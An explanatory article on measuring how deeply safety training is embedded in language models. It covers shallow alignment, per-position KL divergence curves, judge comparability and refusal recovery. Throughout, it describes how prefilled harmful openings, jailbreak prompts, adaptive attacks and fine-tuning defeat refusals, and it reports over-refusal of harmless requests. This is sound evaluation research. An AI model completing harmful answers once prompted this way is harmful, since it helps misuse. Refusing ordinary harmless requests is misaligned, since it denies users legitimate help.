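# Measuring how deeply safety training is embedded in a language model

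## What does it mean for safety training to be deep?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A sampling rule picks one, the software appends it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

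Developers build chat models in two stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces the base model, which continues any text plausibly and often continues a harmful request with a harmful answer. Instruction and safety training then turns the base model into the aligned model, the version for release. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it generates answers and the training process rewards the ones people prefer. Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B are base models, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT are their aligned counterparts.

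The safety behaviour researchers test most often is refusal, where an aligned model declines to help a user with something harmful. Alignment depth is the general name for how firmly training has embedded that behaviour. Researchers can't observe depth directly, so they infer it from tests, and its meaning varies somewhat from test to test.

### Refusal in ordinary use

In the basic test, the tester gives the model a list of harmful requests, and a judge (a person or another model) decides which answers are harmful. The share of harmful answers is called the harmfulness rate, or the attack success rate (ASR) if the tester also applies an attack.

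Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They tested models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted only a 5 as harmful. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and its aligned counterpart gave none. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% for the base model and 2.1% for the aligned one.

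Recent commercial models also do well on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on policy-violating requests, up from 97.27% for its predecessor. After Claude Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, a LessWrong commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, called this kind of test "saturated". Scores this close to 100% hardly distinguish one model from the next.

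A low harmfulness rate means that a model refuses under ordinary conditions, but it does not show what the refusal depends on. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefill, which is text that someone places at the start of the model's answer and that the model must continue.

### Shallow safety alignment

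Safety alignment is shallow, in the sense that Qi and colleagues gave the term, if training changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A limiting case makes the danger plain. Take a harmful request x and a harmful answer h, whose first token is h₁. Suppose training pushes the probability of h₁ down to 0 and leaves the probability of everything after it at 1. Then

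P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁) = 0 × 1 = 0.

Ordinary testing will never produce this answer, so the model's harmfulness rate is zero. Yet if anything supplies the first token, h₁, the model completes the harmful answer with certainty. No real model is this extreme, but the example shows why we cannot use the harmfulness rate, which estimates the probability of a harmful answer, to measure how far into the answer the training reaches.

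Qi and colleagues call the opposite deep safety alignment. In a deeply aligned model, the probability of a harmful continuation stays low after the answer has begun with any number of harmful tokens, up to some large limit. The model then goes back to refusing, which is called refusal recovery.

Some evidence suggests that real models are nearer the shallow end. Their refusals are formulaic. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and an aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To test how much of the models' safety depends on those few words, Qi and colleagues took the base versions of both models, which had received no safety training, started every answer with a stock refusal, and let the models write the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge rated harmful.

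| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest opening, the Gemma base model did better (1.0%) than the aligned Gemma model did unaided (2.1%), even though its weights were unchanged. On this test, a model with no safety training is indistinguishable from a safety-trained one if its answers begin with five fixed words. The 2024 paper claims that even "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. That somewhat overstates the result, at least for Llama, where the base model scored 5.4% and the aligned model scored zero. The experiment shows only that a shortcut exists. To test whether safety training uses it, Qi and colleagues compared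 aligned and base models at each output position and found that the difference was concentrated in the first few.

A base model can continue a refusal it was never trained to give. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this to the tendency of next-token prediction to extend whatever has already begun. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each actual next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high, for both refusals and harmful answers. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so it learns less from training on the remainder.

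Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the correct next token already has a probability above 1 − ε, the squared norm of the softmax Jacobian (how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to the model's raw scores) stays below 2ε, so the training signal almost vanishes as that probability approaches 1. However, the measured probabilities were closer to 0.5 than to 1, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is so loose that every distribution satisfies it. Lyu and colleagues accept that their data support only a soft version of the assumption. The mechanism is still plausible, but the proof covers only an idealised model.

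Qi and colleagues give a simpler explanation that does not rely on a theorem. People who write training examples do not naturally write answers that begin by helping and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so there is little to penalise later in the answer.

Neither group says how many tokens count as "few". The formal definition in Lyu and colleagues requires the aligned model to match its training data up to some position t₁ and to stay close to the base model beyond some later position t₂, but it sets no upper limit on t₂. Shallowness is a matter of degree, and it is not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as shallow, citing the 2024 work, but reports a design that spreads the effect of training over a stretch of assessment before the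 model answers or refuses.

### Other senses of depth

Depth can mean more than how far into the answer training reaches. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues say that safety depth may have several dimensions, including whether a model keeps its safety properties after later adaptation. Depth in this sense is how much fine-tuning, or other tampering with the weights or internal activations, it takes to remove the refusals, and a handful of training steps can be enough.

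An experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that reach and effort are different properties, even though a change confined to a few tokens ought to be easy to reverse. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples that start harmfully and turn back to a refusal. The resulting model recovered far more often from harmful openings, which is a large gain in reach. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the model, and the effort required had increased only slightly.

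Depth can also refer to how the network represents safety internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at various points in an answer and examined the model's hidden states there. The further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly those states separated harmful text from harmless text. A model can therefore contain a clear internal signal that its answer is harmful while it continues writing it. Whether anything in the network uses that signal is a separate question, and output tests and internal tests may well give different answers to it.

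Lyu and colleagues object specifically to defining depth by token count. If models continue whatever text has begun, then harmful text that appears late in an answer can take over just as it can at the start, even after a long refusal. A model could refuse for a hundred tokens and still be vulnerable at the next one, so the number of tokens would be the wrong measure of depth.

Depth may also mean how well learned values generalise, which is a different question. The *Deep Value Benchmark* tests whether models learn the value behind a set of preferences or only the surface features of those preferences. Nine models generalised the underlying value at an average rate of 0.30, which is below chance.

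### Reliability, validity and comparability

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows from the social sciences the distinction between an unobservable construct and its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. A ruler measures height almost directly, but researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from income, education or occupation, and each choice builds in assumptions. Alignment depth is much more like socioeconomic status, because it also has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

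A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, or close to it. If someone measures a person's height many times with an unbiased ruler, the readings differ slightly and their average approaches the true value. With a language model, the tester samples new answers under the same settings and checks how much the results vary. Many testers do not report this variation. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

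Qi and colleagues report spreads of at most 1.4 percentage points in their refusal-prefix experiment. Llama-2-7B-Chat has a harmfulness rate of 0 ± 0 in that experiment but 1.5 ± 0.2 as the starting point of their fine-tuning experiments. The spreads on these two figures are too small to explain the gap, so some setting presumably differed. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, is one setting that can matter. Anthropic found in July 2026 that safety instructions in the system prompt helped Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better.

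*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes validity as having measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon. A reliable test can lack validity completely. In the limiting case above, the harmfulness rate is zero on every repetition and is useless as a measure of depth. Divergence from the base model has a different problem, which Qi and colleagues point out. It shows that the aligned model differs from the base model at some position, but not that the difference is in the direction of safety.

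No one knows the true depth of a model's safety training, so measures of depth have to be validated indirectly. Tests meant to measure the same property should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied a version of this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Rankings from the refusal benchmarks often correlated weakly with each other, and some correlations were near or below zero. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since refusal may itself be several properties. Even so, that possibility makes it hard to infer depth from a single refusal score.

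Comparability asks whether a number means the same for two models. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of heights on dating websites, in which both men and women overstated their height but men did so more often and by a larger amount. A bigger sample would not repair a comparison between the two groups, because the error itself differs by group. Judges of model output can err in the same uneven way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as

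E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Working backwards, the judge must catch 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones for the first system, against 90% and 30% for the second. The whole difference in apparent safety comes from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the two rates must also estimate comparable quantities to begin with: success on a single attempt and success on the best of fifty attempts are different things, even though both go by the name of ASR.

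The problem also occurs with real judges. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, used eight judges to score the same outputs from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct under attack. Llama-2 had the higher attack success rate under one classifier, 4.4% to 1.9%, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Under another classifier it had the lower rate, 3.5% to 7.7%. Human labels, all from a single annotator, showed little difference between the models. Raising the cutoff on a five-point scale so that only the top score counted as a success, as Qi and colleagues do, lowered one rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

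By contrast, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared two judges across 79 models and found that they disagreed about how high the success rates were but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The two findings are compatible. Switching judges probably has little effect on the order of models with very different success rates, but it can change the order of two models with similar rates.

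## How much does safety training change each output position?

The claim that safety training mainly affects the first few output tokens comes from comparing an aligned model with its base model. The comparison uses per-position KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are at each output position.

### Computing the curve

The tester starts with a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, and fixes both. To measure position k, the tester gives both models the request plus the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and records the probability that each model assigns to every possible next token. Neither model writes anything. Both score the same text, so the luck of sampling cannot explain a difference between them. The divergence of the aligned distribution P from the base distribution Q is

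KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, which the two models must share. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The tester then averages over many examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a paper on safety training for reasoning models, write the average at position k as

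D(k) = (1 / Nₖ) × Σ KL(P_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)),

where Nₖ is the number of answers that are at least k tokens long and the sum runs over those answers. Plotting D(k) against k gives a curve, and shallow safety alignment should appear as a curve that starts high and drops quickly.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see how this works. Suppose "Sure" begins a harmful answer and "I" begins a refusal. At the first position, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.1, while the aligned model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is

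0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.9) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.1) = −0.145 + 2.139 ≈ 1.99 nats.

Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, suppose the base model still splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between carrying on and turning to a refusal, and the aligned model splits it 0.85 to 0.15. Now the divergence is

0.85 × ln(0.85 / 0.9) + 0.15 × ln(0.15 / 0.1) = −0.049 + 0.061 ≈ 0.01 nats.

By this measure, training has changed the first position more than 150 times as much as the later one.

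### The 2024 curves

Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests from a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then computed the divergence between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-7B at each token position in those answers, and did the same for the Gemma-7B pair. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. This is their main evidence that real safety training relies on the shortcut of a stock refusal opening.

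Qi and colleagues describe the result as a KL "budget" that training has spent mostly on the opening. The metaphor comes from reinforcement learning, where developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. It is exact for text that the aligned model writes itself, because the average divergences at each position then add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete answers. But they scored answers written by a third model, which the aligned models would almost never produce, and on that text the sum doesn't equal the overall divergence. Their curve instead shows how differently the aligned model behaves from a model with no safety training when an answer has already gone wrong for k tokens, which is probably more useful for safety.

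### Reducing the curve to a number

A curve is enough to show that a model's safety training is shallow, but ranking several models requires a single number. That number could be the share of the total divergence that falls within the first few positions, or the position at which the divergence drops below a chosen threshold. Both measures lose information, as three invented models with 100-token answers show.

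| Model | Nats at each of the first 5 positions | Nats at each of the next 95 | Share in the first 5 | First position below 0.05 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.01 | 91% | 6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.001 | 91% | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 51% | None |

Models A and B score the same on both measures, although training changed A ten times as much. The share also depends on the length of the answers. If they ran to 400 tokens with the same low divergence at the end, A's share would fall from 91% to 72% without any change in the model. The threshold measure is less sensitive to length but depends heavily on the cutoff. C's divergence never drops below 0.05 nats, but it drops below 0.15 nats at position 6, as A's does.

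Reporting the total divergence next to the share would deal with the problem of scale, and cutting all answers to one length would deal with the problem of length. If a model's decision comes at token 20 in one answer and token 60 in another, averaging merges two sharp peaks in divergence into one low hump. As k grows, short answers drop out, so the average rests on fewer examples and the far end of the curve describes only the longest answers. A threshold also assumes that the divergence falls once and stays low, which is not true of every model.

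### Is the difference about safety?

Training teaches a base model to chat as well as to be safe, and both contribute to the divergence. The model learns to follow instructions, to recognise the markers that separate the user's turn from its own, and to open its answers in a certain tone. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had noticed similar token-by-token patterns. They connect their result to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a format. If that is right, some of the early peak would appear even in a chat model trained without examples of refusals.

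Later tokens are also easier to predict, as Lyu and colleagues found in base models. Where grammar and topic leave only one plausible next word, both models predict it, so the curve should decline somewhat after almost any kind of training.

A strong tendency to refuse would still show up at predictable positions, though. Suppose the base model gives 0.99 to the natural continuation and 0.01 to a turn towards refusal, while the aligned model gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is about 1.6 nats, which would stand out on any of these curves. More generally, by Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence at some position is 0.01 nats, the two models' probabilities of starting a refusal there differ by at most about 7 percentage points.

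But small differences can add up over a long answer. Suppose that at each token of a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.1% chance of switching to a refusal and the aligned model has a 2% chance, and that neither ever switches back. The divergence is only about 0.04 nats per position, roughly a fiftieth of the first-token figure in the worked example. Yet after 100 tokens, the base model would have started refusing about 10% of the time and the aligned model about 87% of the time. So even when a low tail shows that training changed little at each step, the two models' answers can end very differently.

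### Direction and choice of text

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the worked example, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 1.99 nats, while the divergence of the base model from the aligned model is 2.38. The gap widens as training suppresses the harmful token more strongly. If the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the first figure rises only to 2.29, and it can never exceed ln 10, or about 2.30. The second rises to 5.89 and has no upper limit. The usual direction, aligned from base, therefore barely distinguishes strong suppression from nearly total suppression. The reverse direction separates them easily, but tiny probabilities can then dominate the average.

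The choice of text matters at least as much, because identical curves can have opposite implications for safety. If the text is a harmful answer, a low tail means that the aligned model behaves much like the base model once the answer has started. A low tail on a refusal could simply mean that the base model can also continue a refusal, which is harmless.

More recent papers use different text and compare different pairs of models. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a model with the same model given a safety instruction in its prompt. Sun and colleagues compared reasoning models before and after safety training. *ShallowDefend* examines a model that learns to write a short assessment of the request and a decision to comply or refuse before it replies.

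| Source | Distributions compared | Text scored | Shape on harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | Aligned model and base model | Answers by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo | High for the first few tokens, then low |
| Fu and colleagues | Same model with and without a safety instruction | The model's own answers | Peak in the first 10 tokens, decay after 30 |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning model after and before safety training | Answers in a safety dataset | High throughout |
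| *ShallowDefend* | Chat model after and before training, both with the same instructions | The original chat model's replies, without those instructions | Spread over the opening, peak near the usual decision point, then fading |

Only Qi and colleagues used a true base model. Many developers never release one, so outsiders cannot draw the original curve for their models. In papers, "base" often means the model that training started from. Both models in *ShallowDefend*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, were already chat models that refused some harmful requests. A curve that starts from such a model measures only the latest round of training. If the curve is low, the new training may have done little, or the starting model may already have had the behaviour.

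### Controls

The most obvious control is to plot the same curve for ordinary requests with harmless answers. Divergence that appears for both kinds of request probably reflects style or general instruction following, while the additional divergence on harmful requests is more likely to reflect safety training.

After Sun and colleagues trained their reasoning models, divergence was high and sustained on safety data but very low on general data. This makes a global change of style an unlikely explanation for the high divergence on safety data. The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, however, because they designed their method to keep divergence low on general data. To protect general reasoning, the method trains on safety and reasoning problems together and removes the part of each safety update that would conflict with the reasoning objective.

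A change of style that appears only when a request looks dangerous would also pass this test. A harder baseline would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because some of a model's divergence from its starting model can come from refusing such requests unnecessarily. Before Sun and colleagues added training against over-refusal, their model refused an average of 47.67% of the harmless requests in three over-refusal tests, compared with 4.67% for the starting model. With that training, it refused 22.33%.

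Fu and colleagues controlled for style in another way, by comparing Qwen3-0.6B's output distributions with and without a safety instruction in the prompt. Both distributions came from the same weights, so differences in general chat training could not affect the comparison. The researchers scored 500 of the model's own answers to harmful requests, using a symmetric version of KL divergence to avoid choosing a direction. The divergence still peaked early in the answer. This is good evidence that safety considerations matter most at the start of an answer, although the experiment measured the effect of an instruction rather than of training.

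Fu and colleagues also asked whether the peak comes from the position itself or from the words that occur there. "Sure" is nearly always near the start of an answer, so an average by position can't separate the two. For each token, they split the divergence into a baseline predicted from position alone and an excess specific to that token. Words that signal compliance, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", had a large excess. So did formatting tokens, including the word "Title" and the double asterisk that begins bold text. For the tokens they plotted, the excess was larger than the baseline.

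Those ten tokens were selected for having the highest divergence, so their excess was bound to be large. The list is still informative because a title or bold heading, though harmless in itself, often means that the model has started writing the document the user asked for. Compliance can show up in formatting as well as in words like "Sure", and a count of tokens from the start of the answer would not show this.

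### What the height of the curve represents

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical account of what the curve measures. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens and assuming that the model writes the rest. Each new token moves this expectation up or down. Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared size of that move:

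Iₜ = E[(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)²].

Suppose a model starts half its responses with "Sure" and the other half with "I", and gives a harmful answer always after "Sure" and never after "I". Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 1 or 0 after it. The first position has harm information of 0.25, and every later position has none, because the first token already determines whether the answer is harmful. The sum of harm information over all positions equals the total variance in harm.

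Young then considers training that minimises λ times the expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model. When λ is small, the divergence at position t is at most of the order of λ²Iₜ, so training barely changes a position where the choice of token hardly affects whether the answer is harmful. On this account, the curve shows which positions determine whether the answer is harmful, rather than how hard that outcome is to reverse.

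The result is weaker than the paper's claim that divergence "tracks" harm information, because it is only an upper bound. Divergence must be small where there is little harm information, but it can also be small where there is a lot. The derivation also assumes that each position has its own parameters, while a real language model uses the same weights at every position. In addition, it applies to answers that the model writes itself, whereas Qi and colleagues took their measurements on harmful answers imposed from outside. The result is still helpful as an interpretation, and it suggests that if a model makes its decision later, the peak should move later too.

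### Models that reason before they answer

*ShallowDefend* partly tests that idea. Its curve compares the model before and after training, with both versions given the same instructions to assess the request and state a decision. The divergence is spread across the tokens where the assessment would be, rather than concentrated on the first few. It peaks near where the decision usually appears, then gradually disappears.

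The paper explains the decline by saying that the decision largely determines the reply. The scored text does not quite support this, because it consisted of replies from the original chat model, which was not instructed to write an assessment or a decision. The decision point marks where decisions fall when the models write their own answers. The curve therefore shows that training had its largest effect around that position, but not that the models converge because they have just read a decision. For Qwen3-8B there is a further mismatch, since the model was trained with its built-in reasoning on but the divergence was measured with it off.

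The more useful comparison in the experiment is with a third model, the original chat model without the special instructions. Both instructed models, trained and untrained, differed sharply from it at the first token and stayed different throughout. Someone who compared only the trained model with the original might have concluded from the high, sustained curve that the training was deep, when much of the divergence came from the change of prompt.

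In *SAVeR²*, the curve stays high across output positions, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a deep and persistent change in both the reasoning and the final answer. Their training begins by teaching the model a fixed pattern for harmful requests: assess the request, identify the intent, justify the judgement, refuse and redirect. Learning this pattern will change the model at many output positions, including some unrelated to whether it would resist an attack. The training clearly improved safety, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's average score across their safety tests from 44.03 to 92.80. But a sustained curve in a reasoning model may reflect the pattern as well as the safety, and a comparison with a model that had learned only the pattern would help to separate the two.

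### Does the curve predict robustness?

These papers offer only limited evidence that the curve predicts robustness, because they draw curves for a few related models and report attack results alongside them. For instance, the model that Qi and colleagues retrained to recover from harmful openings had both higher divergence at later positions and lower attack success, but the retraining targeted those positions and could have caused both changes separately. To show that the curve predicts robustness, a study would need to compute a number from the curve for a range of models, then attack those models and check whether the numbers predicted the results.

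Fu and colleagues made a more demanding comparison by testing two trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B against several attacks. ThinkSafe, an existing method, trains the model on a fixed set of refusals that it wrote earlier when given a safety instruction. OPSA, their own method, has the model write new answers during training and moves its probabilities at each token towards those of a copy given the safety instruction. Divergence here is measured from that copy, so a lower value means a closer match to safe behaviour. OPSA had the lower curve, which is unsurprising because its training directly minimises this kind of divergence. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent.

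| Attack | Before training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful opening placed in the answer | 51.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Jailbreak prompts written by people | 42.5 | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| Persuasive rewording | 17.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Repeated attempts by an attacking model that adapts to replies | 49.5 | 25.8 | 33.8 |

In all five models that Fu and colleagues trained, the lower curve went with better resistance to harmful openings. In this model and two of the other four, it also went with worse resistance to the adaptive attack. The curves differ at the positions where an attack that supplies the opening tokens acts. But an attack that rewrites the request changes x, so a curve drawn for the original request is little help in predicting how the model will respond to the new one.

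In *ShallowDefend*, the curve understates how much protection training adds. It shows the trained and untrained models converging after the usual decision point, but two tests found that training still added protection beyond that point. The first test forced each model to begin with a decision to refuse and then inserted the start of a harmful reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, training gave substantial extra protection that faded gradually as the insertion grew longer, while on Qwen3-8B the gain was marginal. The second test forced a decision to comply, and the trained versions of both models still gave safe replies far more often than the untrained ones. The two tests used different text from the curve, which may explain the disagreement, and small differences that add up over a reply could also contribute.

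## Does a model refuse after a harmful answer has begun?

Divergence from the base model shows where training changed the next-token probabilities, but not what the model will write after a harmful answer has begun. The prefill test checks this directly by having the tester write the opening of a harmful answer and letting the model continue.

### The test and its curve

The tester takes a harmful request x and a harmful answer h, and places the first k tokens of h in the model's turn, as though the model had written them. The model continues from there, and a judge decides whether the continuation is harmful. The judge should see the request and the continuation but not the prefill, which would otherwise count against a model that didn't write it. Over many requests, the share of harmful continuations is ASR(k), and refusal recovery is

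R(k) = 1 − ASR(k).

With k = 0 there is no prefill, so ASR(0) is the ordinary harmfulness rate.

This definition of recovery is generous, since a continuation that changes the subject or turns into nonsense scores the same as a refusal. Late refusals need a separate rule, because a model can write several harmful paragraphs and then apologise. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prefilled 384 answers by Qwen-3-8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. The model reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 of them, but 136 of those were harmful, typically because the reasoning came after the harmful content. A judge that only looked for apologetic phrases could have scored many of them as recoveries.

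Two numbers can summarise the curve. The half-recovery length is the smallest k at which R(k) falls to 50%. The average recovery is the area under the curve from 0 to a maximum length K, divided by K.

### The 2024 curve

Qi and colleagues ran the test on the 330 HEx-PHI requests. They took the openings from the GPT-3.5-Turbo answers they also used for the divergence curve. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the spread over three runs.

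| Tokens supplied | ASR (%) | Refusal recovery (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 42.1 ± 0.9 | 57.9 |
| 10 | 51.5 ± 1.6 | 48.5 |
| 20 | 56.1 ± 2.5 | 43.9 |
| 40 | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 43.0 |

Linear interpolation between these points, starting from full recovery at k = 0, gives a half-recovery length of about 9 tokens and an average recovery of about 50% over the first 40 tokens.

The first five tokens of harmful text produce almost three quarters of the ASR at 40 tokens. Going from 20 tokens to 40 adds 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the spread at 20. More harmful text makes no detectable difference after about the first 20 tokens, so asking "how many tokens deep" is no longer useful past that point for this model over the range tested.

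The curve also levels off well below 100%. If training suppressed only the first token, the limiting case of shallow alignment, ASR would jump to 100% as soon as the tester supplied that token. The gap may arise because training protects some requests however long the prefill is, or because the model often fails to write an answer bad enough to get the judge's top score. Even the Llama-2 base model reached only 68.6% on these requests without a prefill, and 57.0% is about five sixths of that. A base model given the same prefills would be the right baseline, because any recovery it also shows does not come from safety training.

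When recovery levels off this close to 50%, a small change in ASR can greatly change the half-recovery length. If a stricter judge lowered ASR by 8 points at every length, recovery would level off at 51%, and the half-recovery length would go from 9 tokens to more than 40. The average recovery would only rise from 50% to 57%. The average depends on K, and is 66% over the first 10 tokens, but it is still the safer measure if the tester states K.

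The spreads in the table come from repeating the test on the same requests and openings. Choosing a different set of 330 requests would add a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two models tested on different requests is weak evidence that the models differ.

### Newer models

Newer models have not done better. When Bach and colleagues supplied a full target opening instead of a few tokens, ASR was 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the oldest of the four models, but 85.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.1% for Qwen-3-8B. With a four-token opening, ASR for Llama-3.1 was 47.5%, near the five-token figure for Llama-2 in 2024, but it nearly doubled with the full opening.

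The 23.0% for Llama-2 is hard to reconcile with the 2024 curve, where five tokens were enough to reach 42.1%, since both groups tested the same released model. Their requests and openings probably differed, because Bach and colleagues used AdvBench, a different list of harmful instructions. Such a large difference for the same model suggests that absolute prefill scores can't be reliably compared across papers.

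Other studies also find that ASR rises with prefill length, but they differ on the pattern of the rise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, prefilled answers to 100 AdvBench requests and found that ASR rose significantly as the prefill got longer. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) reports a steady rise for models adapted with two existing methods on data that was 10% harmful. With the paper's own method, a version that learned stock refusals lost protection faster as prefills grew than a version that learned to tailor its refusal to the request. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes a collapse in protection once a harmful continuation is under way.

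*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on harmful answers that had already run for 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens. The attack success rate (ASR), averaged across models and lengths, was 49.6% before a new form of safety training and 21.7% after it. After the training, three of the models (Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B) had an ASR of 5.5% or less at every length, so the other two must still have averaged at least 46%.

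### Fifty models and 23 kinds of prefill

Most of these studies vary the length of one kind of prefill on a few models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) instead tests 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from six providers. The researchers, who worked at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, left a systematic study of prefill length to future work, so their results don't show how refusal rates change as the prefill gets longer.

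Their main test set was ClearHarm, a list of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 prefills, five variants of each of 23 kinds. A copy of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed wrote the prefills for 20 of the kinds, and simple programs made the rest by distorting text. A full run on one model therefore produces more than 20,000 answers.

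Two models judged each answer without access to the prefill. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored how far the answer would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. Qwen3Guard gave a yes or no. The headline figures count an attack as successful only if both judges did. This reduces false positives but misses any harmful answer that either judge overlooks.

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. Both treat a strategy (one of the 23 kinds) as successful on a request if any of its five variants works. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one strategy succeeds. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the single most successful strategy succeeds:

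ASR_any = mean over requests of (max over strategies of success)

ASR_best = max over strategies of (mean over requests of success)

The any-strategy rate is always at least as high as the best-strategy rate. If one strategy works on half the requests and a second works only on the other half, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 100%. The best-strategy rate describes an attacker who uses one strategy for all requests, while the any-strategy rate describes an attacker who tries every strategy on each request.

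Repetition alone can create a wide gap between the two rates. If a model gives a harmful answer on 2% of attempts regardless of the prefill, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% in five attempts and about 90% in 115. To separate the effect of prefilling from that of repetition, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests in that condition, so its near-perfect any-strategy rate under prefilling is only weak evidence that prefilling made a difference. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most often without prefills, so their results are better evidence of the effect of prefilling.

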